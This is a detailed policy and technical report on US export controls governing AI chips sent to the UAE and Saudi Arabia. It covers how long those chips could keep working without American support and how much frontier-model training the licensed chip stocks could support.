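American officials worried mainly about G42's connection to China, and G42's first concessions addressed that worry. In 2024 it removed equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei and sold its stake in ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, according to CoinGape. Microsoft invested in G42 the same year.

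G42 now runs its compliance under a programme it calls the Regulated Technology Environment. In *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* (Combs, 2026), Talal Al Kaissi, who now heads Core42, describes the programme as covering the physical security of the sites and controls on who may use the systems. He says it is connected to an assurance agreement involving both governments, and that Microsoft has a part in it. This is the company's own account, and outsiders can't easily check it because BIS keeps individual licences and the accompanying reports confidential.

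The approvals of November 2025 also depended on security and reporting requirements, which the Commerce Department did not publish in detail. BIS has an export control officer in the UAE who works with local authorities to catch smugglers. The known conditions cover whether the chips are still where the buyer said they would be and whether Chinese companies are using them. An Emirati or Saudi organisation would not breach these conditions by training a large model for itself.

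### The UAE's special status since July 2026

On 10 July 2026 BIS replaced most case-by-case licensing for the UAE with a list of approved recipients. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, published in the Federal Register, sets out the change. BIS sorts countries into groups that determine how much a buyer there can receive without a licence. It moved the UAE out of the groups for countries that raise concerns about missiles and chemical or biological weapons and into Country Group A:5, with the United States' closest partners.

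The Commerce Department had political reasons for the move. During the war, the UAE had carried out dozens of airstrikes against Iran and intercepted hundreds of missiles, and its officials asked the White House for better treatment in return, according to *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times.

Membership of A:5 did not by itself open the way for AI chips. BIS kept the licence requirement for advanced chips going to the UAE and exempted only shipments in which the final recipient and every end user are approved entities. There are three kinds:

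- **UAE government agencies**, including the defence ministry and the armed forces. Their approval has no expiry date. It does not extend to state-owned companies, or to contractors and grantees of the agencies.
- **Eight American companies** and their subsidiaries: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. Their approval has no expiry date either.
- **G42 and Core42**, until 6 April 2027.

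Anyone else in the UAE still needs a licence but can ask to join the list. The Secretary of Commerce must decide on such a request within 30 days, after consulting the Secretary of State and the national security adviser. Latham & Watkins' *US Eases Export Controls for the UAE* (2026) points out that BIS has not specified what an applicant must submit, so the process is largely untested. Although Emirati state investors control Du, it is not on the list.

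BIS did not list MGX, Abu Dhabi's AI investment fund, as approved, but wrote that it "intends to favorably review" licence applications involving MGX for semiconductors and servers. MGX therefore still needs a licence for each sale, and BIS has not guaranteed approval.

The list doesn't limit quantity, so G42's allowance of 35,000 chips stopped being a cap in July. The American companies at Stargate UAE no longer need their own licences. Nvidia's production and the site's power supply now limit deliveries more than BIS does, at least until April.

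The approval of government agencies could matter more for independent training than any other part of the list. Approved agencies are the only Emirati recipients that can keep importing chips without a licence after April 2027. They also answer directly to the state, so the government could decide what the chips compute without anyone else's agreement. BIS counts a change of end user inside a country as a transfer, even if the machines stay where they are, but transfers to approved agencies are also exempt. In principle, du could hand a cluster to a ministry without a new licence, unless its original licence forbids that.

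The exclusions narrow this route. Every end user must be an approved entity, so a ministry couldn't pass the chips to a state-owned AI company that isn't on the approved list, or to a research institute that it funds by grant. It would have to use its own engineers, or G42 and Core42 while they remain approved. No ministry is publicly known to have bought a large cluster.

### The deadline of 6 April 2027

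G42 and Core42 will lose their approval on 6 April 2027 unless BIS gives notice otherwise. BIS wrote in its explanation of the rule that the two must apply to keep their status if they have not become US companies by then, but it did not define a US company. EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) reports that export-control experts had never seen such a condition and did not know how G42 could meet it. Incorporating in an American state might be enough, or G42 might have to sell a majority stake to Americans or put its most sensitive operations under a separate board that Americans control.

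Whether G42 changes only its registration or also its owners matters a great deal for the UAE's compute latency. If it only registered a parent company in Delaware, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser, would still control it and decide what its clusters do. If American investors bought a majority, the UAE would have more chips on its territory but could direct fewer, because the state could use G42's chips against the owners' wishes only by seizing them.

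Hindustan Times, citing people familiar with the talks, reports that Emirati officials have indicated they plan to sell a majority stake, and Bloomberg reported exploratory discussions in September. The political economist June Park told EnterpriseAM that she expects Abu Dhabi to try to keep the present status instead. A sale would also damage G42's business. G42 sells "sovereign AI" to governments that want their data outside American jurisdiction, and American law enforcement with a warrant can obtain data that US companies hold anywhere. Andrew Leber, a political scientist at Tulane University, told EnterpriseAM that US ownership would "fatally compromise" that offer.

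The UAE has some leverage in the negotiation. Microsoft and the American investment firm Silver Lake own stakes in G42, so they would lose if G42 could no longer buy chips. Emirati funds have also invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

If the deadline passes without an agreement, the effect will be small at first and limited to two companies. The approval covers new shipments and transfers, and BIS did not require G42 to return chips it already has. G42 would have to apply again or seek licences, while American companies and UAE ministries would go on importing. G42 therefore has a good reason to take as many chips as it can install before April.

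### Saudi Arabia's revocable licence

Humain started with the same allowance as G42 in November 2025, but Saudi Arabia has had no equivalent of the UAE's July rule. It is still in Country Group D:4, the missile-concern group that the UAE left, so advanced chips sent to Saudi Arabia need a licence. This applies even to chips for American companies, as it did in the UAE until July. Amazon and xAI therefore need Washington's approval for their Saudi sites, although both are approved in the UAE.

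Park told EnterpriseAM that BIS can revoke the Saudi licence for a particular product or user, and that it "may be ephemeral". She suggested several reasons why the UAE and Saudi Arabia are treated differently. The UAE has been a Major Defense Partner since 2024, a status shared only with India, while Saudi Arabia is a Major Non-NATO Ally. BIS also has an officer in the UAE, which lets it see more of what happens there, and it is unclear whether Humain has a similar arrangement. Links to China do not clearly distinguish the two countries, because Huawei has run a cloud service in Saudi Arabia since September 2023 and Emirati state funds still invest in China.

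The UAE's status is only somewhat more secure than Saudi Arabia's licences, because it rests on a regulation that BIS can amend about as quickly as it can revoke a licence. BIS put the July change into effect the day it announced it, without first inviting public comment. The UAE is protected mainly because reversing its status would openly insult a military ally, whereas BIS could quietly delay or withdraw a single Saudi licence.

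### Remote access and the model-weights control

Until recently, American export rules dealt mainly with where chips went and who received them, so a Chinese company that could not import Nvidia's best chips could try to rent them in another country. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes BIS's earlier advice that selling computing capacity was a service outside its rules, because the provider ships nothing to the customer.

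BIS changed its position in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November. BIS now requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives a large amount of computing power to companies with headquarters in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. The same applies if the company's ultimate parent has its headquarters there. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, BIS's measure of computing speed. BIS multiplies a chip's trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each number it handles, and uses the number format that gives the highest result. An H100 counts for about 15,800 units, so about 750 of them reach the threshold. A GB300 scores highest on 4-bit numbers, at about 60,000 units, so about 200 of them reach it.

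A Gulf operator can't avoid the threshold by spreading a Chinese customer's computing across several buildings, because linked data centres count as one. Suppliers must also find out how the operator checks its customers and whether those customers have Chinese or other restricted owners. If an operator refuses to answer, BIS will presume that the supplier knows of a forbidden use, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. BIS exempted systems that only recommend products or content, such as those used by online shops.

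The rule also covers chips already in a data centre. An operator in Riyadh or Dubai needs permission to start selling large amounts of computing time to a Chinese company, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). G42's licence-free status does not exempt it, because BIS wrote in July that approval does not override controls on particular uses.

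In the same rule, BIS formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration had issued in January 2025. The Diffusion Rule included a control on exporting the weights of certain advanced closed models, meaning models whose developers keep the weights private. A linked provision would have extended American jurisdiction to such weights when a developer abroad produced them with American chips, so a closed frontier model trained in Abu Dhabi on Nvidia hardware could have needed US permission to leave the country. BIS never enforced the Diffusion Rule and announced in May 2025 that it would not, so the repeal changes little in practice. But it removed the only published control that would have applied to a Gulf state's finished model.

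### Is there any limit on training a frontier model?

No published rule limits the size of a training run by an Emirati or Saudi organisation, or reserves frontier training for American companies. The July list applies according to who receives the chips, and the remote-access rule according to whom the chips serve. Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* lists a May 2025 BIS policy statement on chips used to train AI models, but that statement concerned training on behalf of companies from China and other embargoed countries.

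The closest thing to a limit is in how BIS interprets its November rule. Holland & Knight and Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) both report that a licence may be necessary if a data centre's customer, from any country, trains models for a restricted company or supplies models to one. A Gulf lab that rented chips, trained a frontier model and sold it to a Chinese company could therefore make a licence necessary for its data centre. It is less clear whether a licence would be necessary if the lab published the model's weights for anyone to download, because Chinese companies could use them but the lab would not have supplied them to any particular company. A lab that kept its model in its own country, or sold it only to friendly countries, would avoid the question.

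Individual licences might contain stricter terms. The Commerce Department mentioned only security and reporting requirements when it approved the sales to G42 and Humain, and there is no public evidence of a cap on training. Reporting could still give Washington early warning, particularly if the companies must disclose who uses the clusters and for what.

Private companies are a more effective obstacle at the largest sites. OpenAI has no commercial reason to let G42 use Stargate UAE to train a competing model, and as an operator it can refuse without BIS's help. Nobody has such a veto at du's clusters, KAUST or Humain's own cloud, but those sites are smaller.

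Washington could also decide later to require a licence for any very large training run on American chips abroad. BIS could do this the way it introduced the remote-access rule, which it released in mid-November. That rule took effect within days and covered chips that had been in foreign data centres for years. The courts might not accept such a licence rule. WilmerHale notes that BIS had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed the bill, and then acted without it. A licence rule would also depend on the two states still wanting American chips. After a break with Washington, they would have much less reason to obey it.

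## How long would the chips keep working without American support?

If the American partnerships ended, most of the chips already installed in the Gulf would probably still work a year later. A competent operator without spare parts might lose 3 to 10 per cent of them in that time. Losing American engineers would cause more trouble at first than chip failures, because they are due to run the largest sites. One air strike could also destroy more chips than years of wear would.

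The table shows what would happen to each kind of support. The row on licensed software is the least certain because it depends on private contracts.

| Support | Supply cutoff | Service cutoff | Hostile break |
|---|---|---|---|
| New chips and spare parts | Stop at once | Stop at once | Stop at once |
| Repairs | Continue until parts run out | Local staff only | Local staff only |
| Firmware and driver updates | Continue | Stop, but installed versions keep running | Stop, but installed versions keep running |
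| Licensed software | Continues | Subscriptions may lapse | Probably lost on seized machines |
| Cloud control systems | Continue | Stop at American-run sites | Stop at American-run sites |
| Engineers | Stay | Americans leave | Americans leave |

### Wear and spare parts

In a supply cutoff, the main problem is broken hardware that nobody can replace. The best public evidence comes from training runs, where engineers count interruptions, or faults that stop the job. An interruption seldom destroys a chip, and a restart or a new drive often fixes the server. Meta's report on its Llama 3 models (2024) lists 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 H100s, or nearly eight a day. With eight GPUs per server, that is about 3.8 a day per 1,000 servers.

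Meta later recorded a lower interruption rate. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers in a recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs. Hardware caused 78 per cent of them. GPU memory was the largest single cause, at 23 per cent, while faults in the GPUs' computing circuits had fallen to 7 per cent after Meta isolated malfunctioning chips.

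Faults inside the GPU caused about 31 per cent of the interruptions. If each of those faults had permanently disabled a GPU, Meta would have lost roughly 3.3 per cent of its GPUs a year. The true figure could be lower, because some memory errors disappear after a reset, or higher, because Meta counted some GPU faults in another category.

Newer chips may fail more often. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that H100s have memory errors about three times as often as the older A100s. Larger clusters may also be less reliable. Salpekar and colleagues put the failure rate for 100,000 GPUs at one every 18 minutes, nearly three times the rate expected from their smaller job, although *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites an estimate of one every 30 minutes. Tripling Meta's rate gives a loss of about 10 per cent a year, a reasonable planning figure for GB300s until operators publish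 their own.

IBM's hardware failure rates look much worse, at 2 to 5 per cent a month according to *ReviveMoE* (2026), and many of the failures needed repair by the vendor. IBM was probably counting servers that needed some repair, because Meta's hardware interruptions also work out at about 5 per cent of servers a month. The IBM rates are still useful as a bad case in which nobody repairs anything.

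The next table applies these rates to the 35,000 chips in G42's or Humain's original allowance, assuming all were running at the start and no spares arrived.

| Assumed rate of loss | Chips left after one year | Chips left after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3 per cent a year (Meta's GPU faults) | 33,800 | 32,700 |
| 10 per cent a year (three times Meta's rate) | 31,500 | 28,400 |
| 2 per cent a month (IBM's low figure) | 27,500 | 21,600 |
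| 5 per cent a month (IBM's high figure) | 18,900 | 10,200 |

The yearly rates are more realistic for an operator with a decent workshop, because technicians can repair servers with drives, power supplies and network cards from dead ones. Network links need few replacements. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* reports that 0.057 per cent of the links between servers and switches failed each month at Alibaba. With one link per chip, a cluster of 35,000 chips would lose about 20 links a month, and a few hundred spares would last two years. Cooling is a bigger worry, since Nvidia sells most GB300s in liquid-cooled racks of 72 and one leak can idle the whole rack.

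A state could also train on part of its fleet and hold the rest in reserve. *AIReSim* (2026) describes a simulator that estimates how many spares a cluster needs at a given failure rate and repair time. Suppose the state trained on 30,000 of its 35,000 chips, kept the other 5,000 as replacements and repaired nothing. The reserve would last about 17 months at a loss of 10 per cent a year, seven and a half months at 2 per cent a month, and three months at 5 per cent a month. A three-month run would just fit even at the highest of these rates.

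Losses may also slow after the first months. *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) describes a cluster of several thousand GPUs where machines that had failed once were more likely to fail again, even after repair, so the engineers excluded them before large runs. An operator that did the same would lose some capacity early, but the remaining machines would be more reliable on average.

### Software and engineers

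A service cutoff would end updates and outside help. The drivers and firmware already on the machines would keep running, and local engineers could keep using and modifying much of the basic software for training, including Linux and the PyTorch library, because it is open source. But Nvidia would no longer supply fixes for new faults in its own code. Over time, newer training software would require newer drivers, so the operator would have to keep using old versions of that software or adapt new ones itself.

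Salpekar and colleagues describe a firmware bug in Meta's solid-state drives that switched them to read-only mode and stopped training jobs. A Gulf operator facing such a bug without the manufacturer's help would have to replace the drives or tolerate the failures. Drives are available from several countries, but only Nvidia supplies firmware for its GPUs.

The harder faults need experienced people. A defective chip sometimes returns a wrong number without raising an error, and the training software then spreads the damage through the model. At Meta, such numerical problems caused 37 interruptions. Engineers traced them to seven servers, and the investigations took from several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters in a 2-trillion-parameter model jumped to enormous values. The engineers wrote a tool that runs identical training steps on different servers and compares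 the results. They also wrote software that finds the server responsible when a job hangs, and it was right in 97.8 per cent of about 1,500 tests. A Gulf team could follow the published descriptions, but it would have to build and debug its own versions.

The effect of a service cutoff would differ greatly between sites. Du, KAUST and Humain's own cloud would lose vendor support but keep their operators. Microsoft's customers in the UAE would lose access as soon as Microsoft ended the service. EnterpriseAM notes that much of the software on Gulf chips comes from the American companies OpenAI, Microsoft and Oracle. At Stargate UAE, the handover from OpenAI and Oracle to G42 may be easier than planned. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers*, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had still not signed a lease. If G42 runs the first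 block itself, its engineers will have learned the system before any cutoff.

### Could the United States switch the chips off?

Nvidia stated in December 2025 that its GPUs have no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or backdoors. Customers can't easily verify this for every part of the firmware, but a hidden kill switch would badly damage Nvidia's business abroad if anyone found it. The Gulf states' current chips would probably keep running after a service cutoff.

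Nvidia offers remote monitoring through software now called Fleet Intelligence, which sends data from each GPU system to an external cloud service. Nvidia says the service can detect failing memory and altered firmware. Operators who lost it would get fewer early warnings, but Nvidia says it only monitors the chips.

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States, meaning cloud companies that specialise in AI computing, to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which was originally optional (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The software already covers more than 100,000 GPUs, and Nvidia will also inspect customers' sites after delivery. Core42 and Humain both sell AI computing, so the requirement may well apply to them. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines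 attached* reports that BIS inspectors will be able to use the software to confirm which chips an operator has and where they are, and that Nvidia has announced no penalties for refusing.

Congress is close to making some form of checking compulsory. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025 to stop smuggling to China, would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reports that supporters got the act into the final version of the annual defence bill in early December 2026. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, but it has not yet passed this one. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that companies could comply through inspections,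 signed statements or signals from the chips.

In the signal method, a trusted server at a known place sends a message to the chip, which replies with a cryptographic proof of its identity. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes less than two milliseconds, the chip must be less than 200 kilometres away. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, a paper from the Washington think tank IAPS, suggests using this cheap check first and sending inspectors if something looks wrong. The check would reveal very little about a Gulf training run, because a chip in Abu Dhabi would be in the same place whether it was answering customers' requests or training a national model.

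The act rules out any requirement for a kill switch that could turn chips off, according to wording quoted by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the act. An earlier draft would have prohibited features that could disable a chip without due process, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*.

A stricter proposal could change this. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist who co-sponsors the act, plans a bill next year that would require every advanced chip to check its licence before going online, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). Reuters reported a similar plan of his in 2025, to stop unlicensed chips from starting up. If Congress passed such a law, Washington could end the use of chips made after it took effect by letting their licences lapse. For those chips, a supply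 cutoff would be much more like losing the machines. Gulf buyers therefore have some reason to prefer chips delivered before such a law takes effect.

In a hostile break, Microsoft or Oracle could revoke accounts and delete data before its staff left, and would not need any special feature in the chips to do so. A prudent planner in Abu Dhabi or Riyadh would assume that seized chips would provide no computing power for the first months. Nobody has taken over an AI cluster of this size against its operator's wishes, so there is no precedent for estimating how long the machines would stay out of use.

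### Replacing American chips

If the US cut off supply, a Gulf state could not simply turn to another American supplier. AMD's and Qualcomm's chips need the same US approval as Nvidia's, and no rival yet matches Blackwell for training, according to EnterpriseAM. China is the obvious alternative. Huawei already has a cloud business in Saudi Arabia. In the UAE, however, G42 has removed its Huawei equipment, and the country's ambassador in Washington told The National that "we are not hedging, we are not diversifying".

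Huawei's Ascend 910C, which it began selling widely in 2025, runs at roughly 780 trillion FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic, about a third of a GB300's speed. Replacing 10,000 GB300s would take more than 30,000 910Cs and more electricity. Supply would also be a problem. Eastland reports that Nvidia recently told investors it had stopped selling its H200 chips to China. Chinese AI companies therefore need more domestic chips, which would leave Huawei with fewer to spare.

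Moving the training software to Chinese chips would also take time. Engineers would have to rewrite the code tuned for Nvidia's chips, check that the new chips give the same numerical results, and then find the faults that appear only at scale. *SIGMA* (2025) describes frequent disruptions and numerical errors when training on new types of accelerator. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek, one of China's strongest labs, could not complete a training run on Huawei's Ascend chips even with Huawei engineers in its office, and went back to Nvidia for training. Chinese software has improved since then, but a less experienced Gulf team should allow at least six months after delivery before starting a large run. Chinese chips would be more useful for inference, where faults are easier to isolate, so the state could move its customers onto them and keep the Nvidia chips for training.

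### War damage

Iranian drone attacks in March 2026 damaged two AWS facilities in the UAE and one in Bahrain. The attacks caused structural damage and cut power, and fire suppression systems caused water damage (Markovic 2026, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*). Water can ruin electronics that survive an explosion.

Six months later, AWS said it could not restore access to anything stored only in one of its three UAE zones (groups of one or more data centres). Khaleej Times' *Amazon AWS unable to restore access to Bahrain* (2026), a Reuters report, adds that AWS had exhausted every option for recovering data that customers in Bahrain had not moved in time. Most customers had been able to move because AWS has data centres all over the world. Jesse Marks, a consultant on the region, told EnterpriseAM that a state running its own systems can't move as easily.

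AWS can order new hardware freely, but in September it was still replacing damaged equipment in the UAE and had no completion date. A state under a supply cutoff could not replace its chips. A state with 35,000 chips that lost 10 per cent a year would lose 3,500 in the first year, but a strike on a single building could destroy all of them. A strike could also destroy a training run's data and saved progress, so the state would need copies at another site.

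Emirati companies are already adapting. Aleria, an AI company in a group chaired by Sheikh Tahnoon, considered building one data centre for its Nvidia chips but now plans several. Tom's Hardware reports that officials have hinted at underground data centres.

Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they attacked the Amazon site in Bahrain because it helped provide intelligence to the US military, so a data centre that lost its American tenants in a break with Washington might be a less attractive target. But the UAE's most advanced air defences, including its Patriot and THAAD missiles, are American. If Washington also stopped supplying interceptors, the data centres would be more exposed during the months a training run would take.

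## Are the chips enough to train a frontier model?

The US government authorised 35,000 GB300s for G42 and the same number for Humain. Either company could use its 35,000 chips to repeat the largest publicly known training run, for xAI's Grok 4 (released in July 2025), in four to six months. A run as large as leading labs probably do now would take a year or more on the same chips. These estimates assume that all 35,000 chips are running in one cluster, which no operator in either country has announced. They also leave out experiments, which usually use more computing power than the final run.

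### Working out the size of a run

The size of a training run is the product of four factors:

total FLOP = number of chips × speed per chip × utilisation × time

The number of chips means those working together on the run, not the country's total.

A chip's speed depends on the number format, because it does more operations per second on shorter numbers. Developers have long done most training arithmetic on 16-bit numbers. Nvidia lists a rack of 72 GB300s at 360 petaFLOP per second in this format, or 5 per chip (a petaFLOP is 10¹⁵ operations). That is twice the speed used for the H100-equivalents in the earlier counts. *NVIDIA GB300*, a product page from the server maker SuperX, indicates that the difference is due to sparsity. If half the numbers in a calculation are zeros in a regular pattern, the chip can skip them, and the advertised speed counts the skipped operations as done. Ordinary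 training has few such zeros, so the right speed is 2.5 petaFLOP per second per chip.

Chips calculate faster with shorter number formats. Wccftech lists the GB300 at 5 petaFLOP per second in 8-bit arithmetic and 15 in 4-bit, both without sparsity. But shorter formats are less precise, and rounding errors can spoil a training run, so engineers keep the sensitive calculations in longer formats and get less than the full speed-up. Some developers already train in 8 bits, as the Chinese company MiniMax did for its M2 model.

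Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into useful arithmetic. It stays well below 100 per cent because chips often wait for data from their own memory or from other chips, and faults and restarts lower it further. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume 15 to 35 per cent for pre-training on Nvidia's H800. They chose a lower range than usual because the H800 has the same peak speed as the H100 but slower memory and links. For reinforcement learning they assume 5 to 20 per cent in their main text and even less in their appendix, because the model must first generate long answers to learn from, which uses the chips less efficiently.

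100 days is a reasonable standard for the length of a training run. GPT-4 took 90 to 100 days to train, according to *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025). Longer runs are possible, but they tie up the chips while better methods appear.

With 35,000 GB300s, the peak speed is 35,000 × 2.5 × 10¹⁵, or 8.75 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second. At 35 per cent utilisation, the useful speed is about 3.1 × 10¹⁹. Over 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, the run totals about 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

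### Comparison with known models

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing, publishes estimates of the computation used to train many models. The table shows how long 35,000 GB300s would take to match some of these totals, at 35 per cent utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic.

| Model | Released | Estimated training compute (10²⁵ FLOP) | Epoch's confidence | Days on 35,000 GB300s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
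| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 | Low precision | 8 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 | High precision | 14 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 6.4 | Low precision | 24 |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 46 | High precision | 174 |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 15 | Speculative | 57 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | About 50 | Not graded | 189 |

Epoch's high-precision estimates use known details such as the size of the model and its training data. Where developers published too little, Epoch inferred the compute from benchmark scores. When Epoch tested this method on models with known compute, it was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The GPT-4.5 figure is especially doubtful. In a separate estimate of OpenAI's spending, Epoch assumed that GPT-4.5 trained on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. At 35 per cent utilisation, that is 11 to 49 × 10²⁵ FLOP, well above the 6.4 × 10²⁵ in the table.

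Grok 4 can be used to check the assumed utilisation. Epoch AI estimates that its training took 246 million H100-hours, which at full speed would have produced about 88 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The estimated total of 50 × 10²⁵ implies a utilisation of 57 per cent. xAI may have run its chips unusually well or done part of the work in 8 bits, or one of the estimates may be wrong, since xAI's public statements are vague. A Gulf team that matched xAI's efficiency could do the same amount of computation on 35,000 GB300s in 117 days. At the more cautious 35 per cent, it would need 189 days. These two figures give the range of four to six months, and a new team should expect to take six months or longer.

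### What a frontier run needs in late 2026

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published the training compute of its 2026 models, and there is no well-documented outside estimate. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes that data on closed frontier models have been limited since early 2025. In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run, more than a year after its release.

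I estimate that a frontier run today uses between 10²⁷ and 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The lower figure is based on OpenAI's chip stock. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using about 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. A fifth of those, running for 100 days at 35 per cent utilisation, would produce about 10²⁷ FLOP, twice the Grok 4 figure. The upper figure is based on the growth in frontier training compute, which Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts at about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a run finishing in December 2026 would use about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The 35,000 GB300s would take about a year to reach the lower figure and about five years to reach the upper one.

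By this measure, neither G42's nor Humain's original allowance would give its state full compute latency, even with every chip running. But training compute is only a rough guide to how good a model is. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) says that most of the best models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute. The 35,000 chips could supply three times GPT-4's compute in 24 days. OpenAI improved GPT-5 mainly through better post-training on a smaller model, though Epoch expected the next generation to use much more compute. A team with OpenAI's methods could probably have trained one of the best models of mid-2025 on G42's allowance, but a team without them might get a much worse model from the same compute.

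### Smaller and larger stocks

The next table applies the formula to other Gulf chip stocks for a 100-day run. The last column shows the time needed to match Grok 4 at 35 per cent utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic.

| Stock | Status | 20% utilisation, 16-bit (10²⁵ FLOP) | 35% utilisation, 16-bit (10²⁵ FLOP) | 35% utilisation, 8-bit (10²⁵ FLOP) | Time to match Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KAUST, 2,800 Grace Hoppers | Running | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 16 years |
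| Du and NextGenAI, about 5,600 B300s | Running; chip count estimated | 2.4 | 4.2 | 8.5 | 3.2 years |
| Humain, 6,000 B300s | Planned for late 2026 | 2.6 | 4.5 | 9.1 | 3 years |
| G42 or Humain, 35,000 GB300s | Licensed, November 2025 | 15 | 26 | 53 | 189 days |
| Stargate UAE, 100,000 GB300s | Announced for first 200 MW | 43 | 76 | 151 | 66 days |
| Stargate UAE, 500,000 GB300s | Planned for the full gigawatt | 216 | 378 | 756 | 13 days |

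The largest cluster that either state could probably direct today is the one du runs with NextGenAI. In 100 days, it could train a model with twice the compute used for GPT-4, which is slightly more than Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024. No Saudi cluster publicly known to be running could match even GPT-4's training compute in that time.

The 8-bit column is a best case that assumes the whole run works in 8 bits and the chips reach the same share of their peak speed as in 16 bits. For the H800, Denain and Wu put the 8-bit speed at only about 1.5 times the 16-bit speed. Utilisation matters nearly as much. A drop in utilisation from 35 to 20 per cent has the same effect as losing 15,000 of the 35,000 chips, and a new team could easily lose that much through slow code and faults. Chip failures over a six-month run would probably disable only a few per cent of the chips.

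Only the last two stocks could complete a run larger than Grok 4's within 100 days in 16-bit arithmetic. At its full gigawatt, Stargate UAE would fall within the range for a late-2026 frontier run, but it is not due to reach that size until about the end of 2028.

### One cluster or several

The formula treats every chip as part of one machine. Inside a GB300 rack, each chip can exchange data with the others at 1.8 terabytes per second, according to SuperX. Between racks, Nvidia provides each chip with 800 gigabits (0.1 terabytes) per second, one-eighteenth as much. Engineers therefore divide the work so that the chips that exchange the most data are in the same rack.

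When training is split between cities, all the chips at a site have to share the same long-distance fibre. Suppose two sites train a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, each working on different data. After every step, the sites must combine their adjustments to all 405 billion parameters. At four bytes each, that is 1.6 terabytes in each direction. If the exchange has to finish within a second so that the chips don't sit idle, the link must carry about 13 terabits per second. That is a lot for a long-distance connection, but dedicated fibre between nearby cities could handle it. The sites can also combine their adjustments less often, which reduces the traffic but can make the training less effective.

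Joining two large, similar clusters is therefore hard but not hopeless. Epoch AI expects that leading developers may spread training over more clusters once they can't make runs much longer. Joining the UAE's present clusters would help less. Joining Du's two clusters would add at most about 4,000 H100-equivalents to the 14,000 in the larger one. The two may also use different generations of chip, in which case the faster chips would wait for the slower ones unless engineers divided the work unevenly.

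The same problem affects the UAE's plan to split the 5 GW campus to protect it from attack. A single 200 MW site full of GB300s could still train a model larger than Grok 4. But a full-gigawatt run would need several sites, and the state would also have to protect the links between them.

Electricity is a smaller obstacle. Each GB300 draws up to 1,400 watts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets*. To estimate a cluster's power, Epoch AI's *Estimation* multiplies the chips' power by 1.82 to cover the other hardware, then increases the result to cover cooling and electrical losses. If cooling and losses add 20 per cent, as Epoch assumed for Grok 4, each chip needs about 3 kilowatts at peak and 35,000 chips need about 107 MW. The Middle East Institute's ratio of 2 kilowatts per chip gives 70 MW, and Humain's plan for its B300s works out at about 2.3 kilowatts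 each. The first block of Stargate UAE could power 35,000 chips on any of these figures, but at 3 kilowatts each it could power only about 65,000 GB300s rather than 100,000.

### Experiments cost more than the final run

Before a large run, developers test designs at small scale to learn which still work in larger models. They also train models that fail or that they never release, generate synthetic data (text that one model writes to train another) and repeat post-training many times.

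Epoch estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and another $1.8 billion on inference. Final training runs for released models accounted for about $500 million, or 9.6 per cent of the research and development total. Epoch took the spending figures from press reports of documents for OpenAI's investors, which included projections for the last months of the year. It also made assumptions about how OpenAI spread research costs over time.

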